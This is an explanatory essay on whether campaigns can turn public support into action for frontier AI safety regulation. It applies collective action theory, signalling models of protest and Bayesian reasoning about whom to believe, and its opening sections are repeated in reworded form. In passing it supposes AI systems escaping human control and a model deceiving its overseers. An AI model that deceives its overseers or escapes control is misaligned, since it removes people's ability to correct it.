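# Can campaigns mobilise the public for AI safety regulation?

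## What a direct stake is, and why people without one seldom act

Campaigns for AI safety regulation try to get ordinary citizens to press governments to control the most capable artificial intelligence systems, known as frontier AI. The campaigners fear harm on a very large scale, either from people losing control of a system that acts on its own or from a system helping someone build a weapon that kills en masse. Some people who build frontier AI share this fear. Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety-testing team at the AI company Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10%. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* reprints his remark.

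Most citizens have lost nothing to frontier AI so far, but many of them tell pollsters that governments should regulate it. It is harder to know whether messages, leaders and organisations can turn that support into action.

### What campaigners ask for

The demands on governments range from fairly mild to drastic. The milder ones are testing (outsiders examine a model for dangerous abilities before its release), audits (outsiders check whether a company follows its own safety procedures) and liability (a company or its managers answer in court for the damage). In March 2026, a coalition of faith groups, conservative media figures, labour unions and progressive organisations included versions of these in *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*. Hardin (2026) announced it in *"This is What it Means to be Pro-Human" Declares Broad Coalition* for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns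 on AI risk. The declaration calls for independent safety standards and for criminal penalties against executives whose systems cause catastrophic harm. For highly autonomous systems that people may be unable to control, it also calls for a review before development begins, by overseers who could forbid the project.

On 3 September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill that goes further, pausing advanced AI development until a federal regulator has set safety rules and banning superintelligence permanently, according to the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. Superintelligence means, roughly, AI that outdoes people at mental work, but campaigners and legislators define it differently. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, includes any system that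 can match human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The Future of Life Institute uses a stricter definition, AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks.

The institute organised its own statement in October 2025, as Bloomberg Law reported in *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) gives the full wording. The signatories want a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and controllably, and until there is "strong public buy-in". Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed, said this was not a ban "in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. The buy-in condition would, at least in principle,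 let the public veto development.

Other campaigners want a treaty. Enikos' *Stop The AI Race* covered a protest outside OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters, where demonstrators asked the United States and China to agree on a ban. One of them, a former software engineer, reasoned that if Anthropic alone slows down, OpenAI takes the lead, and if the United States alone slows down, China does.

Campaigners mostly ask citizens for a few minutes of their time. ControlAI's *How You Can Help* has tools for emailing, writing to or phoning a representative about the risk of extinction, and says this takes one to three minutes. The form on the Future of Life Institute's *Contact your Legislators* page finds the user's representatives, drafts a message and sends it with a click. PauseAI's *Take action* lists emails alongside more demanding work: joining a local group, donating, handing out flyers,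 lobbying officials and marching. Irreplaceable asks people to sign a demand and to walk out on 20 October 2026.

### Stakes that fall on one person and stakes that fall on everyone

A direct stake is a gain or loss from a policy that falls on particular people rather than on everyone. An illustrator who loses commissions to an image generator has a direct stake in the law on AI and copyright. A family beside a planned data centre has one in the planning rules, and a shareholder in an AI company has one in the opposite outcome. By contrast, if a rule requiring developers to check whether their models can help make a bioweapon prevented an attack, it would protect people who had never heard of it as much as those who campaigned for it.

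A threat to all humanity gives everyone a stake in regulation and a reason to want it, but it gives hardly anyone a selfish reason to work for it. Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI* quotes a young man on a London march who spoke of "a risk to all humans on the planet". That stake is real, and for anyone who would die in the catastrophe it could hardly be larger. But it is no larger for one citizen than for the next, and a citizen who campaigns gets no protection that the others don't.

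Campaigners mix direct stakes with shared ones. The organisers at Irreplaceable refuse to give up "our careers, our backyards, our privacy, or our lives" for the profits of AI companies. Careers and backyards are direct stakes for some readers, while everyone shares the last item. This mixture may well be good campaigning, but it makes the results hard to interpret, because a head count at such a walkout doesn't show how many people came about their jobs and how many came about extinction.

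### The collective action problem

Protection from a catastrophe is what economists call a public good, because once it exists, nobody can keep people who did not contribute from enjoying it. In *The Logic of Collective Action*, the economist Mancur Olson (1965) argued that self-interested members of a large group will not act on a shared interest unless something compels them or rewards them individually. This contradicted a long-common assumption in democratic thought that people with a shared interest would band together to pursue it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* lays out the reasoning as a dilemma. If the supply of the good is inadequate, one more contribution will not make it adequate, and if the supply is adequate, a person can have the good without contributing. A selfish person therefore keeps their money in both cases and becomes a free rider.

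A short formula, which William Riker and Peter Ordeshook made familiar in the 1960s in their work on voting, turns the dilemma into a sum. A person acts if

pB + D > C

where p is the chance that this one act decides the outcome, B is the benefit if it does, D is the satisfaction of acting whatever happens, and C is the cost in time, money or trouble.

P is the least familiar of the four terms. All the numbers from here on are illustrative. Suppose a lawmaker will publicly support an AI bill once enough constituents have written, and the number of letters needed is equally likely to be any number from 1 to 1,000. As long as fewer than 1,000 people have written, the next letter has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the one that wins the lawmaker's support. Suppose also that this support has a 1 in 10,000 chance of deciding whether the bill passes. Multiplying the two chances gives p = 1 in 10 million.

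Suppose a letter has a 1 in 10 million chance of getting a bill passed, and the bill is worth $1,000 to the person writing. The writer's expected personal benefit from the letter is then $0.0001. If the letter takes three minutes and the writer's time is worth $20 an hour, writing it costs $1, which is 10,000 times as much. The cost still exceeds the personal benefit when the writer's own survival is at stake. If the bill cut their risk of death by one percentage point and they valued their life at $10 million, the bill would be worth $100,000 to them, but the expected benefit of the letter would be only one cent.

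Even a worker with a direct stake, who would keep a job worth $50,000 because of the bill, can expect a return of only half a cent from acting. People with direct stakes are easier to mobilise mostly for reasons other than the size of the benefit (B). There are often few of them, and each member's effort counts for more in a small group. A company that faces $1 billion in compliance costs, and thinks its lobbying has a 1 in 1,000 chance of stopping the bill, can justify spending up to $1 million on lobbyists. Workers may already belong to a union, which offers its members things that outsiders do not get and can then call on them for other causes. That probably helps explain why Irreplaceable lists a nurses' union, National Nurses United, among its partners.

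### When caring about other people changes the sum

In 2007, Aaron Edlin, Andrew Gelman and Noah Kaplan proposed a solution to this problem, again for voting, by dropping the assumption that people count only their own benefit. Suppose the letter-writer values a dollar to a stranger at one cent, a weight of 0.01. If the bill brings $1,000 to each of 300 million other people, the writer values that benefit at 0.01 × 300 million × $1,000, or $3 billion. The writer should then be willing to give up as much as $300 for a one-in-ten-million chance of doing that much good, which is far more than the dollar's worth of time the letter takes.

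The argument also holds in large countries. *Counting how votes count*, in Science News, explained that as the population grows, the payoff to society rises and the chance of being decisive falls. Voting can be rational so long as the payoff rises at least as fast as the chance falls. If the population doubles to 600 million and p halves to 1 in 20 million, the answer is still about $300.

It does depend on what the citizen believes, and on how far the citizen's sympathy stretches:

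| What the citizen believes or feels | Return on the act |
|---|---|
| The case above | $300 |
| The policy has only a one in ten chance of bringing the benefit | $30 |
| Harm to 300 million people feels no worse than harm to 3 million | $3 |
| The act is a thousand times less likely to matter (p = 1 in 10 billion) | $0.30 |
| The policy will cost each person $1,000 | minus $300 |

The last row is a reason to write to the same lawmaker against the bill. So altruism alone is not enough to recruit someone for AI regulation. The person must also think that the danger is real, that the proposed rule would reduce it, and that a letter might make a difference. Campaigners seem to know this. PauseAI tells readers that emails are ["completely overpowered"](#), and ControlAI tells them that every message makes a massive difference.

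## What a direct stake is, and why people without one seldom act

Campaigns for AI safety regulation try to get ordinary citizens to press governments to control the most capable AI systems, known as frontier AI. The campaigners fear harm on a very large scale, either from people losing control of a system that acts on its own or from a system helping someone build a weapon that kills large numbers of people. Some of the people who build frontier AI share this fear. Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety-testing team at the AI company Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10%. Campaigners reprint his remark in Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI*.

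Most citizens who read such a remark have lost nothing to frontier AI so far. Many of them tell pollsters that governments should regulate it. It is harder to know whether messages, leaders and organisations can turn that agreement into action.

### What campaigners ask for

The demands on governments range from fairly mild to drastic. The milder ones are testing (outsiders examine a model for dangerous abilities before its release), audits (outsiders check whether a company follows its own safety procedures) and liability (a company or its managers answer in court for damage its models cause). In March 2026, a coalition of faith groups, conservative media figures, labour unions and progressive organisations made demands along these lines in *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*. Hardin (2026) announced it in *"This is What it Means to be Pro-Human" Declares Broad Coalition* for the Future of Life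 Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. The declaration calls for independent safety standards and for criminal penalties against executives whose systems cause catastrophic harm. For highly autonomous systems that people may be unable to control, it also calls for a review before development begins, by overseers with the power to forbid the project.

A pause goes further. On 3 September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to halt advanced AI development until a federal regulator has set safety rules, and to ban superintelligence permanently (Office of Senator Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*). Superintelligence means, roughly, AI that outdoes people at mental work, but campaigners and legislators set different thresholds. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* covers any system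 that can match human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The Future of Life Institute sets a higher threshold, requiring AI to be able to outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks.

In October 2025 the institute organised its own statement (Bloomberg Law, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) gives the full wording. The signatories want a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can do it safely and controllably, and until there is "strong public buy-in". Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed, said this was not a ban "in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. The buy-in condition would, at least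 in principle, give the public a veto.

Other campaigners want a treaty. Enikos' *Stop The AI Race* covered a protest outside OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco, where demonstrators asked the United States and China to agree on a ban. One of them, a former software engineer, argued that if Anthropic alone slows down, OpenAI takes the lead, and if the United States alone slows down, China does.

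Campaigners mostly ask citizens for a few minutes of their time. ControlAI's *How You Can Help* has tools for emailing, writing to or phoning a representative about the risk of extinction, and lists the time as one to three minutes. The form on the Future of Life Institute's *Contact your Legislators* page finds the user's representatives, drafts a message and sends it at a click. PauseAI's *Take action* lists emails alongside more demanding work, including joining a local group, donating, handing out flyers, lobbying officials and marching. Irreplaceable asks people to sign a demand and to walk out on 20 October 2026.

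### Stakes that fall on one person and stakes that fall on everyone

A direct stake is a gain or loss from a policy that falls on particular people rather than on everyone alike. An illustrator who loses commissions to an image generator has a direct stake in the law on AI and copyright. A family living beside a planned data centre has one in the planning rules, and a shareholder in an AI company has an opposing stake. A rule might instead require developers to check whether their models can help make a bioweapon. If that rule prevents an attack, it protects people who had never heard of it as much as those who campaigned for it.

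A threat to all humanity would give everyone a reason to want regulation, but it would give hardly anyone a selfish reason to be the person who works for it. Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI* quotes a young man on a London march who spoke of "a risk to all humans on the planet". If he is right about the danger, the stake could hardly be larger for anyone who would die in the catastrophe. But it is no larger for one citizen than for the next, and citizens who campaign for regulation get no more protection from it than those who don't.

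In practice, campaigners mix direct stakes with ones everyone shares. The organisers at Irreplaceable refuse to give up "our careers, our backyards, our privacy, or our lives" for the profits of AI companies. Careers and backyards are direct stakes for some readers, while everyone has a stake in the last item. Mixing them may well be good campaigning, but it makes the results hard to interpret, because a head count at such a walkout can't show how many people came about their jobs and how many about extinction.

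### The collective action problem

Protection from a catastrophe is what economists call a public good, because once it exists, nobody can stop people who did not contribute from enjoying it. In *The Logic of Collective Action*, the economist Mancur Olson (1965) argued that self-interested members of a large group will not act on a shared interest unless something compels them or rewards them individually. Democratic thinkers had long assumed that they would. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* presents the reasoning as a dilemma. If the supply of the good is inadequate, one more contribution will not make it adequate, and if the supply is adequate, one can have the good without contributing. A selfish person contributes nothing in either case, and becomes a free rider.

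A short formula, which William Riker and Peter Ordeshook made familiar in the 1960s in their work on voting, turns the dilemma into a sum. A person acts if

pB + D > C

where p is the chance that this one act decides the outcome, B is the benefit if it does, D is the satisfaction of acting whatever happens, and C is the cost in time, money or trouble.

The term p is the least familiar of the four. Suppose a lawmaker will publicly support an AI bill once enough constituents have written, and the number of letters needed is equally likely to be anything from 1 to 1,000. As long as fewer than 1,000 people have written, the next letter has a 1 in 1,000 chance of winning the lawmaker's support. Suppose also that this support has a 1 in 10,000 chance of deciding whether the bill passes. Multiplying the two chances gives p = 1 in 10 million. All the numbers in this calculation and its variants are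 illustrative.

If the bill is worth $1,000 to the person writing, the selfish return on the letter is $1,000 divided by 10 million, or $0.0001. Three minutes of that person's time, at $20 an hour, is worth $1, which is ten thousand times as much. The selfish return is still too small when the writer's own survival is at stake. Suppose the bill cuts the writer's risk of death by one percentage point, and the writer values their life at $10 million. B is then $100,000 and pB is one cent, a hundredth of the value of the time the letter takes.

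A direct stake does not make the expected return worth the effort either. A worker who would keep a job worth $50,000 because of the bill gets an expected return of half a cent from acting. People with direct stakes are mostly helped by things other than the size of B. They are often few in number, so each person's effort counts for more. A company that faces $1 billion in compliance costs, and thinks its lobbying has a 1 in 1,000 chance of stopping the bill, can justify spending up to $1 million on lobbyists. Workers may already belong to a union, which offers its members things that outsiders do not get, and whose officers can then ask them to support other causes. Irreplaceable lists a nurses' union, National Nurses United, among its partners.

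### When caring about other people changes the sum

Aaron Edlin, Andrew Gelman and Noah Kaplan proposed a solution in 2007, again with voting in mind. They dropped the assumption that people count only their own benefit. Suppose the letter-writer values a dollar to a stranger at one cent, a weight of 0.01. If the bill brings $1,000 to each of 300 million other people, the writer values that benefit at 0.01 × 300 million × $1,000, which is $3 billion. The writer should then be willing to give up as much as $300 for a one-in-ten-million chance of bringing it about, far more than the dollar's worth of time the letter takes.

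The argument still holds in large countries. *Counting how votes count*, in Science News, explained that a larger population raises the payoff to society but lowers p, the chance of being decisive. Voting may be rational as long as the payoff grows at least as fast as p shrinks. If the population doubles to 600 million and p halves to 1 in 20 million, the expected payoff is still about $300.

It does depend on what the citizen believes, and on how far the citizen's sympathy stretches:

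| What the citizen believes or feels | Return on the act |
|---|---|
| The case above | $300 |
| The policy has only a one in ten chance of bringing the benefit | $30 |
| Harm to 300 million people feels no worse than harm to 3 million | $3 |
| The act is a thousand times less likely to matter (p = 1 in 10 billion) | $0.30 |
| The policy will cost each person $1,000 | minus $300 |

The last row is a reason to write to the same lawmaker against the bill. So altruism alone does not recruit anyone for AI regulation. A citizen also has to think that the danger is real, that the proposed rule would reduce it, and that a letter might matter. Much campaign material tries to strengthen that last belief. PauseAI's organisers call emails to politicians "completely overpowered", and ControlAI credits thousands of messages from the public with part of its support among British lawmakers. Both groups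 want readers to act, so their claims are weak evidence about the size of p.

Steelman disputes the social version in *The Paradox of Voting*, written for the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, arguing that a single vote almost certainly does nothing for anybody else and that an hour of volunteering would do more good. The first claim is true, but a tiny chance of an enormous benefit can still be worth a dollar. The second is a stronger objection, because for a citizen who cares about strangers, the letter has to do more good than other ways of helping them, as well as being worth the cost of the stamp.

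If writing a letter has an expected benefit of $300 and a cost of a dollar, nearly everyone who favours regulation should be writing one, but few do. Perhaps people put p far lower than 1 in 10 million, or their concern doesn't grow in proportion to the number of people affected, or they never make the calculation. That leaves D, the satisfaction of acting, which can come from a sense of duty, from anger, or from the company of other marchers. Organisers can increase D, and they can reduce C by providing a form that drafts the letter, which cuts the time needed from three minutes to one.

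### Conscience constituents

The sociologists McCarthy and Zald (1977) approached the same puzzle by looking at organisations. *Resource Mobilization and Social Movements* sorts the public by its relation to a movement. Adherents believe in the movement's goals. Constituents give an organisation resources, such as money, labour, facilities or the legitimacy of their name. Bystanders watch without taking a side, and opponents resist. People in any of these groups may or may not stand to gain directly if the movement wins. A conscience constituent gives resources but does not stand to gain directly. McCarthy and Zald adapted the term from the writer Michael Harrington, who had used it for middle-class liberals sympathetic to the underdog. One of their examples of outside help was the white Northerners who joined the civil rights movement in the American South.

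The term does not quite fit a citizen who campaigns against frontier AI risk, because that citizen would benefit from success along with everyone else, whereas a white Northerner gained little from a desegregated lunch counter in Alabama. But the incentives are much the same, because both would get their share of the benefit whether or not they took part.

William Gamson, another sociologist, thought it made no difference to an organiser whether supporters stood to benefit themselves. He argued that, in Olson's terms, working for someone else's benefit is no more irrational than working for one's own, and that in both cases people need some incentive besides the goal itself to stay in the organisation. McCarthy and Zald agreed about the incentives but kept the distinction, because the two kinds of supporter have different ties to each other and to other groups, so organisers face different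 problems in keeping them.

They also doubted that grievances produce movements. Several studies of the time had found little or no link between people's deprivation and their willingness to take part in collective action. Their example was Medicare, the American health insurance scheme for the elderly. Old people had a direct stake in it, yet the groups that lobbied for it formed only after the legislation was before Congress, through a lobbying organisation that the AFL-CIO, the union federation, had created. Since pensioners needed organisers despite their direct stake, people without one will need them more.

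McCarthy and Zald expected organisations to form wherever sympathisers had money and time to spare, however poor the beneficiaries were. But they thought that organisations that depend on appeals to conscience adherents would tend to use few of their supporters for actual work. A well-funded AI campaign with a long mailing list and a small march would fit that pattern. Both claims were hypotheses, and the two sociologists warned that they had drawn them mainly from American organisations of the left.

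### Agreement, action and how researchers tell them apart

Persuasion turns bystanders into adherents by changing what they think, and mobilisation turns adherents into constituents by getting them to sign, donate, write, march or vote on the issue. A campaign can persuade people without mobilising them. In a funding proposal on Manifund, a website where projects seek donors, the British research group Social Change Lab claimed there was a "mobilization gap" on AI between the majorities who voice concern and the few who take part. It also said that almost no empirical research existed on how to close the gap.

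Part of the gap may come from low salience, meaning that the issue ranks low among the things people care about when they judge politicians. A voter can sincerely favour safety tests for AI and still choose a candidate based on rents and hospitals, and the candidate will notice which issues decided the vote.

To learn whether a message changes anything, researchers use random assignment, letting chance decide who reads the message and who, in a control group, reads something neutral or nothing. The groups then differ in age, politics and temperament only by chance, so the message probably caused any large enough difference between them afterwards. Without random assignment, people who read about AI risk and then sign a petition may have signed because they were already worried.

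Results usually come in percentage points, the difference between two percentages. If 10% of the control group sign a petition and 14% of the readers do, the effect is 4 percentage points, though a campaigner could truthfully advertise a 40% increase. Group size also matters. Social Change Lab proposed about 1,600 participants and eight versions of its survey, which would put about 200 people in each group if the groups were equal. In groups that size, the difference between 14% and 10% is 28 signatures against 20. Luck alone often produces a gap that large, and gaps of up to about six points are unremarkable.

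What researchers measure matters at least as much. Some record opinions, some record intentions ("I would write to my representative"), and some record a behavioural outcome, meaning an action they observed. More people usually state an intention than carry it out, and this difference is called the intention-action gap. Olson's problem may explain the gap. Ticking a box in a survey takes almost no effort, so C is close to zero and almost any sympathy is enough, whereas writing the letter takes time and effort.

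## Leaders and citizens as strategic players: the theory

A citizen deciding whether to write to a lawmaker has to guess how many other people will write, and whether the campaigner who asked for the letter is right about the danger. The lawmaker then has to guess why the citizen wrote. Economists and political scientists use game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide, to work out what each would conclude if they reasoned carefully.

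### When to believe a warning

Few citizens can check for themselves whether a frontier AI system might escape human control. They depend on people who say they know, and many of those people stand to gain or lose money, votes or reputation from what they say. A careful listener therefore asks how likely the speaker would be to give the same warning if there were no danger.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, expresses that thought in numbers. Suppose a citizen starts with a belief of 0.2 that the danger is real, or odds of 1 to 4. (The numbers in this and later examples are illustrative.) A long-standing critic of the AI industry then warns of catastrophe. The citizen thinks this critic would warn with probability 0.9 if the danger were real and 0.8 if it were not. Dividing 0.9 by 0.8 gives 1.125, and multiplying the odds by that figure gives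 1.125 to 4, a belief of 0.22. The warning barely changes the citizen's belief because the critic would probably have given it anyway.

Now suppose an executive at an AI company gives the same warning, although it will frighten customers and invite regulation. The citizen thinks the executive would warn with probability 0.5 if the danger were real and only 0.05 if it were not. The warning therefore raises the odds of danger tenfold, to 10:4, and the citizen's belief that the danger is real to 0.71. But some executives may profit from hype, because investors like to hear that a product is powerful enough to be dangerous. If the citizen thinks this executive would warn with probability 0.8 if the danger were real and 0.6 if it were not, the belief rises only to 0.25.

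| Speaker | Chance of warning if the danger is real | Chance of warning if it is not | Belief after a warning | Belief after no warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critic | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| Executive who loses by warning | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.71 | 0.12 |
| Executive who profits from hype | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.11 |

The critic may know as much as either executive, and may be right, but the citizen can't tell from the warning. Citizens also seldom know an executive's motives. If they think the two motives equally likely, the chances of a warning average 0.65 and 0.325, and belief rises to 0.33. So an opponent of regulation can remove most of the effect of an insider's warning by casting doubt on the insider's motives, without rebutting the warning.

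The last column of the table shows that even a biased adviser can be informative, since the citizen's belief falls by almost half if the critic unexpectedly declines to warn. In 1985 the political scientist Randall Calvert used this kind of reasoning to show that a rational decision maker may do well to consult a biased source. *When biased advice is a good thing* (Myers, 1998) applies the reasoning to foreign policy and argues that when an adviser who usually favours a course of action recommends against it, a leader learns something that a neutral adviser could not have conveyed. A lawmaker who will support AI regulation only if her belief in the danger passes 0.5 should consult the executive who loses by warning, because nothing the critic says can raise her belief that far.

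Calvert's reasoning gives campaigners a reason to recruit unlikely allies, such as the conservative media figures who joined unions and progressive groups in supporting *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*. The advantage may wear off, because once a commentator is known for warning about AI, their next warning is as predictable as a critic's.

Leaders also face a trade-off between advisers who know more and advisers who share their politics. The people who know most about frontier AI systems often work for the companies that build them. *The Choice of Political Advisors* (Migrow, Park and Squintani, 2025) models a leader who can consult a like-minded adviser, a better-informed adviser with a stronger bias, or both. In the model, consulting both is not always best, because the leader may have to drop the like-minded adviser to keep the better-informed one truthful.

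### Credibility without a good reputation

Arthur Lupia and Mathew McCubbins asked in 1998 when a listener should believe someone who is free to lie. In their model, which Lupia (2004) laid out in *The Democratic Dilemma*, a speaker says that an option is "better" or "worse" than the alternative, and the listener then chooses. The listener is unsure whether the speaker knows the answer and whether the two of them want the same thing. The chance that they have common interests is c. A knowledgeable speaker tells the truth if they share the listener's interests and lies if they don't.

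When c is 0.7, a knowledgeable speaker warns with probability 0.7 if there is danger and 0.3 if there is none, so a warning raises a listener's estimate of the probability of danger from 0.2 to 0.37. At 0.5 the speaker is equally likely to warn in both cases, so the listener learns nothing. Below 0.5 the listener can't simply believe the opposite of what they hear, because a speaker who wanted to mislead them would anticipate this and tell the truth. Lupia and McCubbins proved that persuasion requires c to be above 0.5 and some chance that the speaker knows the answer.

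Their result applies when nothing outside the conversation keeps the speaker honest. Three things can substitute for trust: a chance that someone will check the claim, a penalty for lying, and having to spend money or effort to speak. An AI company employee who testifies under oath and hands over documents can persuade listeners who would dismiss the same employee on a podcast. Lupia and McCubbins tested this with coin tosses. Participants earned a dollar for each correct guess. Before guessing, they got advice from someone who might be paid when they guessed right or when they guessed wrong. Some rounds added penalties or verification. Lupia concluded that people can choose competently without knowing the details. But they have to be right about whom to trust, because a listener who mistakes an opponent for a friend will follow bad advice.

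In *Toward an Economic Theory of Leadership* (1998), the economist Benjamin Hermalin considered how leaders can convince followers who have good reason to doubt them. People follow a leader voluntarily, and a leader who knows more than they do has an incentive to mislead them. Every campaign organiser, for example, wants volunteers to think that their campaign is the one that will work. Hermalin's answer was that leaders can lead by example, making a visible effort that would not be worth making if their claim were false.

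Suppose an organiser privately knows whether a lobbying day can succeed. Each day she works on it costs her $200 and is worth $500 to her if the event can succeed, or $50 if it can't. If she gains nothing from misleading volunteers, one day's work is enough to convince them. But if a crowd would bring her $300 in publicity even at a hopeless event, she would gain $150 by working one day to mislead them ($50 + $300 − $200), so one day's work shouldn't convince them. Three days' work should, because she would lose $150 if the event were hopeless ($150 + $300 − $600). A leader with more to gain from misleading people has to sacrifice more before they should believe her. For an AI executive, the equivalent sacrifice might be postponing a profitable release.

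Wallis, Dollery and Ho (2002) objected in *Leadership and Economic Theory* that Hermalin's model leaves out inspiration. This is a serious gap for a theory of campaigns, because some leaders may make acting more satisfying for their followers without changing anyone's beliefs about the odds of success.

### What a lawmaker can learn from a crowd

A lawmaker watching a march is in much the same position as a citizen hearing a warning. She has to judge how many of the marchers would have come anyway.

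In *A Signaling Model of Informative and Manipulative Political Action*, Lohmann (1993) assumes that each citizen has some private information about whether a policy should change, and that acting on it requires some sacrifice. Some extremists march whatever they know, in the hope of manipulating the leader. Other extremists stay at home whatever they know, because an uninformed decision may suit them. Moderates who are nearly indifferent between the policies also stay at home, because the result matters too little to them. The remaining citizens, the activist moderates, march only if their information favours change, so the leader can learn only from them. The leader subtracts the expected number of extremists from the turnout to estimate how many activist moderates marched, and changes the policy if that estimate passes a threshold.

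If 10,000 people march for AI regulation and a lawmaker expected 8,000 committed activists to attend, she takes only the other 2,000 into account. A campaign that doubles its committed membership, and so its usual crowd, gains no influence over a lawmaker who knows its membership figures.

Protesters without a direct stake can therefore be more informative. Suppose 30% of illustrators who are losing work to image generators would join a march if frontier AI were dangerous, and 28% would join even if it were not, because they have their own reasons to protest. Among retired teachers, the figures might be 2% and 0.5%. A retired teacher is then four times as likely to march if the danger is real, while an illustrator is only slightly more likely to. But having no stake isn't sufficient, because someone who has believed for years that AI will kill everyone, and who attends every protest, is an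 extremist in Lohmann's sense even if their motives are unselfish.

Lawmakers can also learn from people who don't act. In Lohmann's later model, *A Signaling Model of Competitive Political Pressures* (1995), people can act for the status quo, act against it or abstain, and the policymaker learns from all three.

In practice, nobody knows exactly how many committed activists to subtract from the turnout. Ekmekci and Lauermann (2024), in *Information Aggregation in Large Protests*, treated their number as random noise. They measured how informative a protest is by comparing this noise with the difference in turnout between when the danger is real and when it is not. Suppose about 8,000 activists would march either way, joined by 3,000 open-minded citizens if the danger were real and 1,000 if it were not. The lawmaker then expects about 11,000 people or 9,000. She initially puts the probability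 that the danger is real at 0.2, and 11,000 people turn up.

| Typical error in her estimate of the activists (standard deviation) | Her belief after seeing 11,000 people |
|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.29 |
| 1,000 | 0.65 |
| 500 | above 0.99 |

The crowd is the same size in every row, so politicians who dislike a protest have good reason to question who is in it. Ekmekci and Lauermann mention Donald Trump's claim that people protesting against Brett Kavanaugh's Supreme Court nomination were paid, and Viktor Orbán's frequent claims that George Soros funds left-wing protests. Senators also worry that some calls to their offices come from bots.

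Making participation take more effort can help, because it keeps away people who have no strong reason to take part. This complicates the advice to make acting as easy as possible. A form that drafts and sends a letter in one minute will produce more letters, but a lawmaker who knows about the form will learn less from each one. Fifty people who travel to her office on a weekday might impress her more than a few thousand identical emails.

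### When more marchers add nothing

In *Public Protests and Policy Making*, Battaglini (2017) proved that a policymaker can learn nothing from a protest if each citizen's information is too imprecise, no matter how many informed citizens there are. This holds even when the policymaker and the citizens want nearly the same thing.

In an election, a fixed rule turns votes into a result, but a lawmaker can't commit in advance to doing what a crowd wants, so she changes policy only if the turnout convinces her. Suppose she will regulate only if she is at least 90% sure that AI is dangerous, while citizens would want regulation at anything above 50%. Taking part requires no effort or sacrifice. One citizen has seen mildly reassuring evidence, of a kind that is right 60% of the time. Should he stay at home?

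His choice matters only if it would change the lawmaker's decision. So he assumes that enough others have marched for one more marcher to bring her belief to exactly 0.9, or odds of 9 to 1. She would count him as having alarming evidence. He knows his evidence is reassuring, so he replaces one alarming signal with a reassuring one. Removing the first and adding the second each divide the odds by 1.5 (0.6 divided by 0.4), which leaves 4 to 1, a belief of 0.8. That is still well above his own threshold of 0.5, so he marches. Everyone else with reassuring evidence reasons the same way, so everyone marches whatever their evidence, and the lawmaker, who foresees this, ignores them.

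A larger population wouldn't help, because its size doesn't enter that calculation, but more accurate signals would. If each signal were right 80% of the time, each step would divide the odds by 4, so his belief would fall to 0.36 and he would stay at home. The number of people who did march would then be informative.

Discussion among citizens can have the same effect as better evidence. In *Social Groups and the Effectiveness of Protests*, Battaglini, Morton and Patacchini (2020) showed that when members of a group pool what they know before deciding, the group behaves like one well-informed citizen, and larger groups make it easier for the policymaker to learn. They had people play the game for money in a laboratory and on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. When citizens and policymaker had strongly conflicting preferences, protests became less informative and policymakers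 responded less to them, as the theory predicted, though players revealed more information than it predicted. Sharing information within groups reduced the problem in both samples. Pooling works because each member brings something new, so a local AI safety group whose members have all read the same essays would gain little from it.

The models also assume that ordinary citizens have relevant information, which is doubtful for frontier AI risk. People who live near a polluting factory know things that a minister doesn't, but hardly anyone outside the AI companies and a few research groups has private evidence about whether a model can deceive its overseers. A lawmaker might therefore reasonably learn very little about the danger from a march of 100,000 people, though she could still learn how many of her voters care about it.

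### How one person's action affects the next

The earlier formula, pB + D > C, left out other people's behaviour. Let N be the number of others whom a person expects to act, and let G(N) be what the person gains by acting rather than abstaining:

G(N) = p(N)B + D(N) − C(N)

Acts are strategic substitutes if G falls as N rises, and strategic complements if G rises with N. When more people act, the satisfaction of acting, D, might rise, and the cost, C, might fall if acting in a larger group is safer. Both effects make acts complements. The chance of being decisive, p, can rise or fall as N rises. Suppose a lawmaker will support a bill once she has 1,000 letters, and a citizen's estimate of how many others will write is typically off by about 100.

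| Letters expected from others | Chance that one more letter is decisive |
|---|---|
| 700 | about 1 in 23,000 |
| 900 | about 1 in 410 |
| 1,000 | about 1 in 250 |
| 1,100 | about 1 in 410 |
| 1,300 | about 1 in 23,000 |

News that more people will write than a citizen had expected can encourage or discourage them from joining in, depending on how many letters they think it will take. Learning that 900 people will write rather than 700 may be a good reason to join them, while learning that 1,300 will write rather than 1,100 may be a reason to leave it to them. ControlAI's report of thousands of messages to British lawmakers could therefore make some readers more likely to write and others less likely. Which effect is larger is an empirical question. Ekmekci and Lauermann cite a field experiment by Cantoni and colleagues in which people became less likely to protest when they expected more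 others to.

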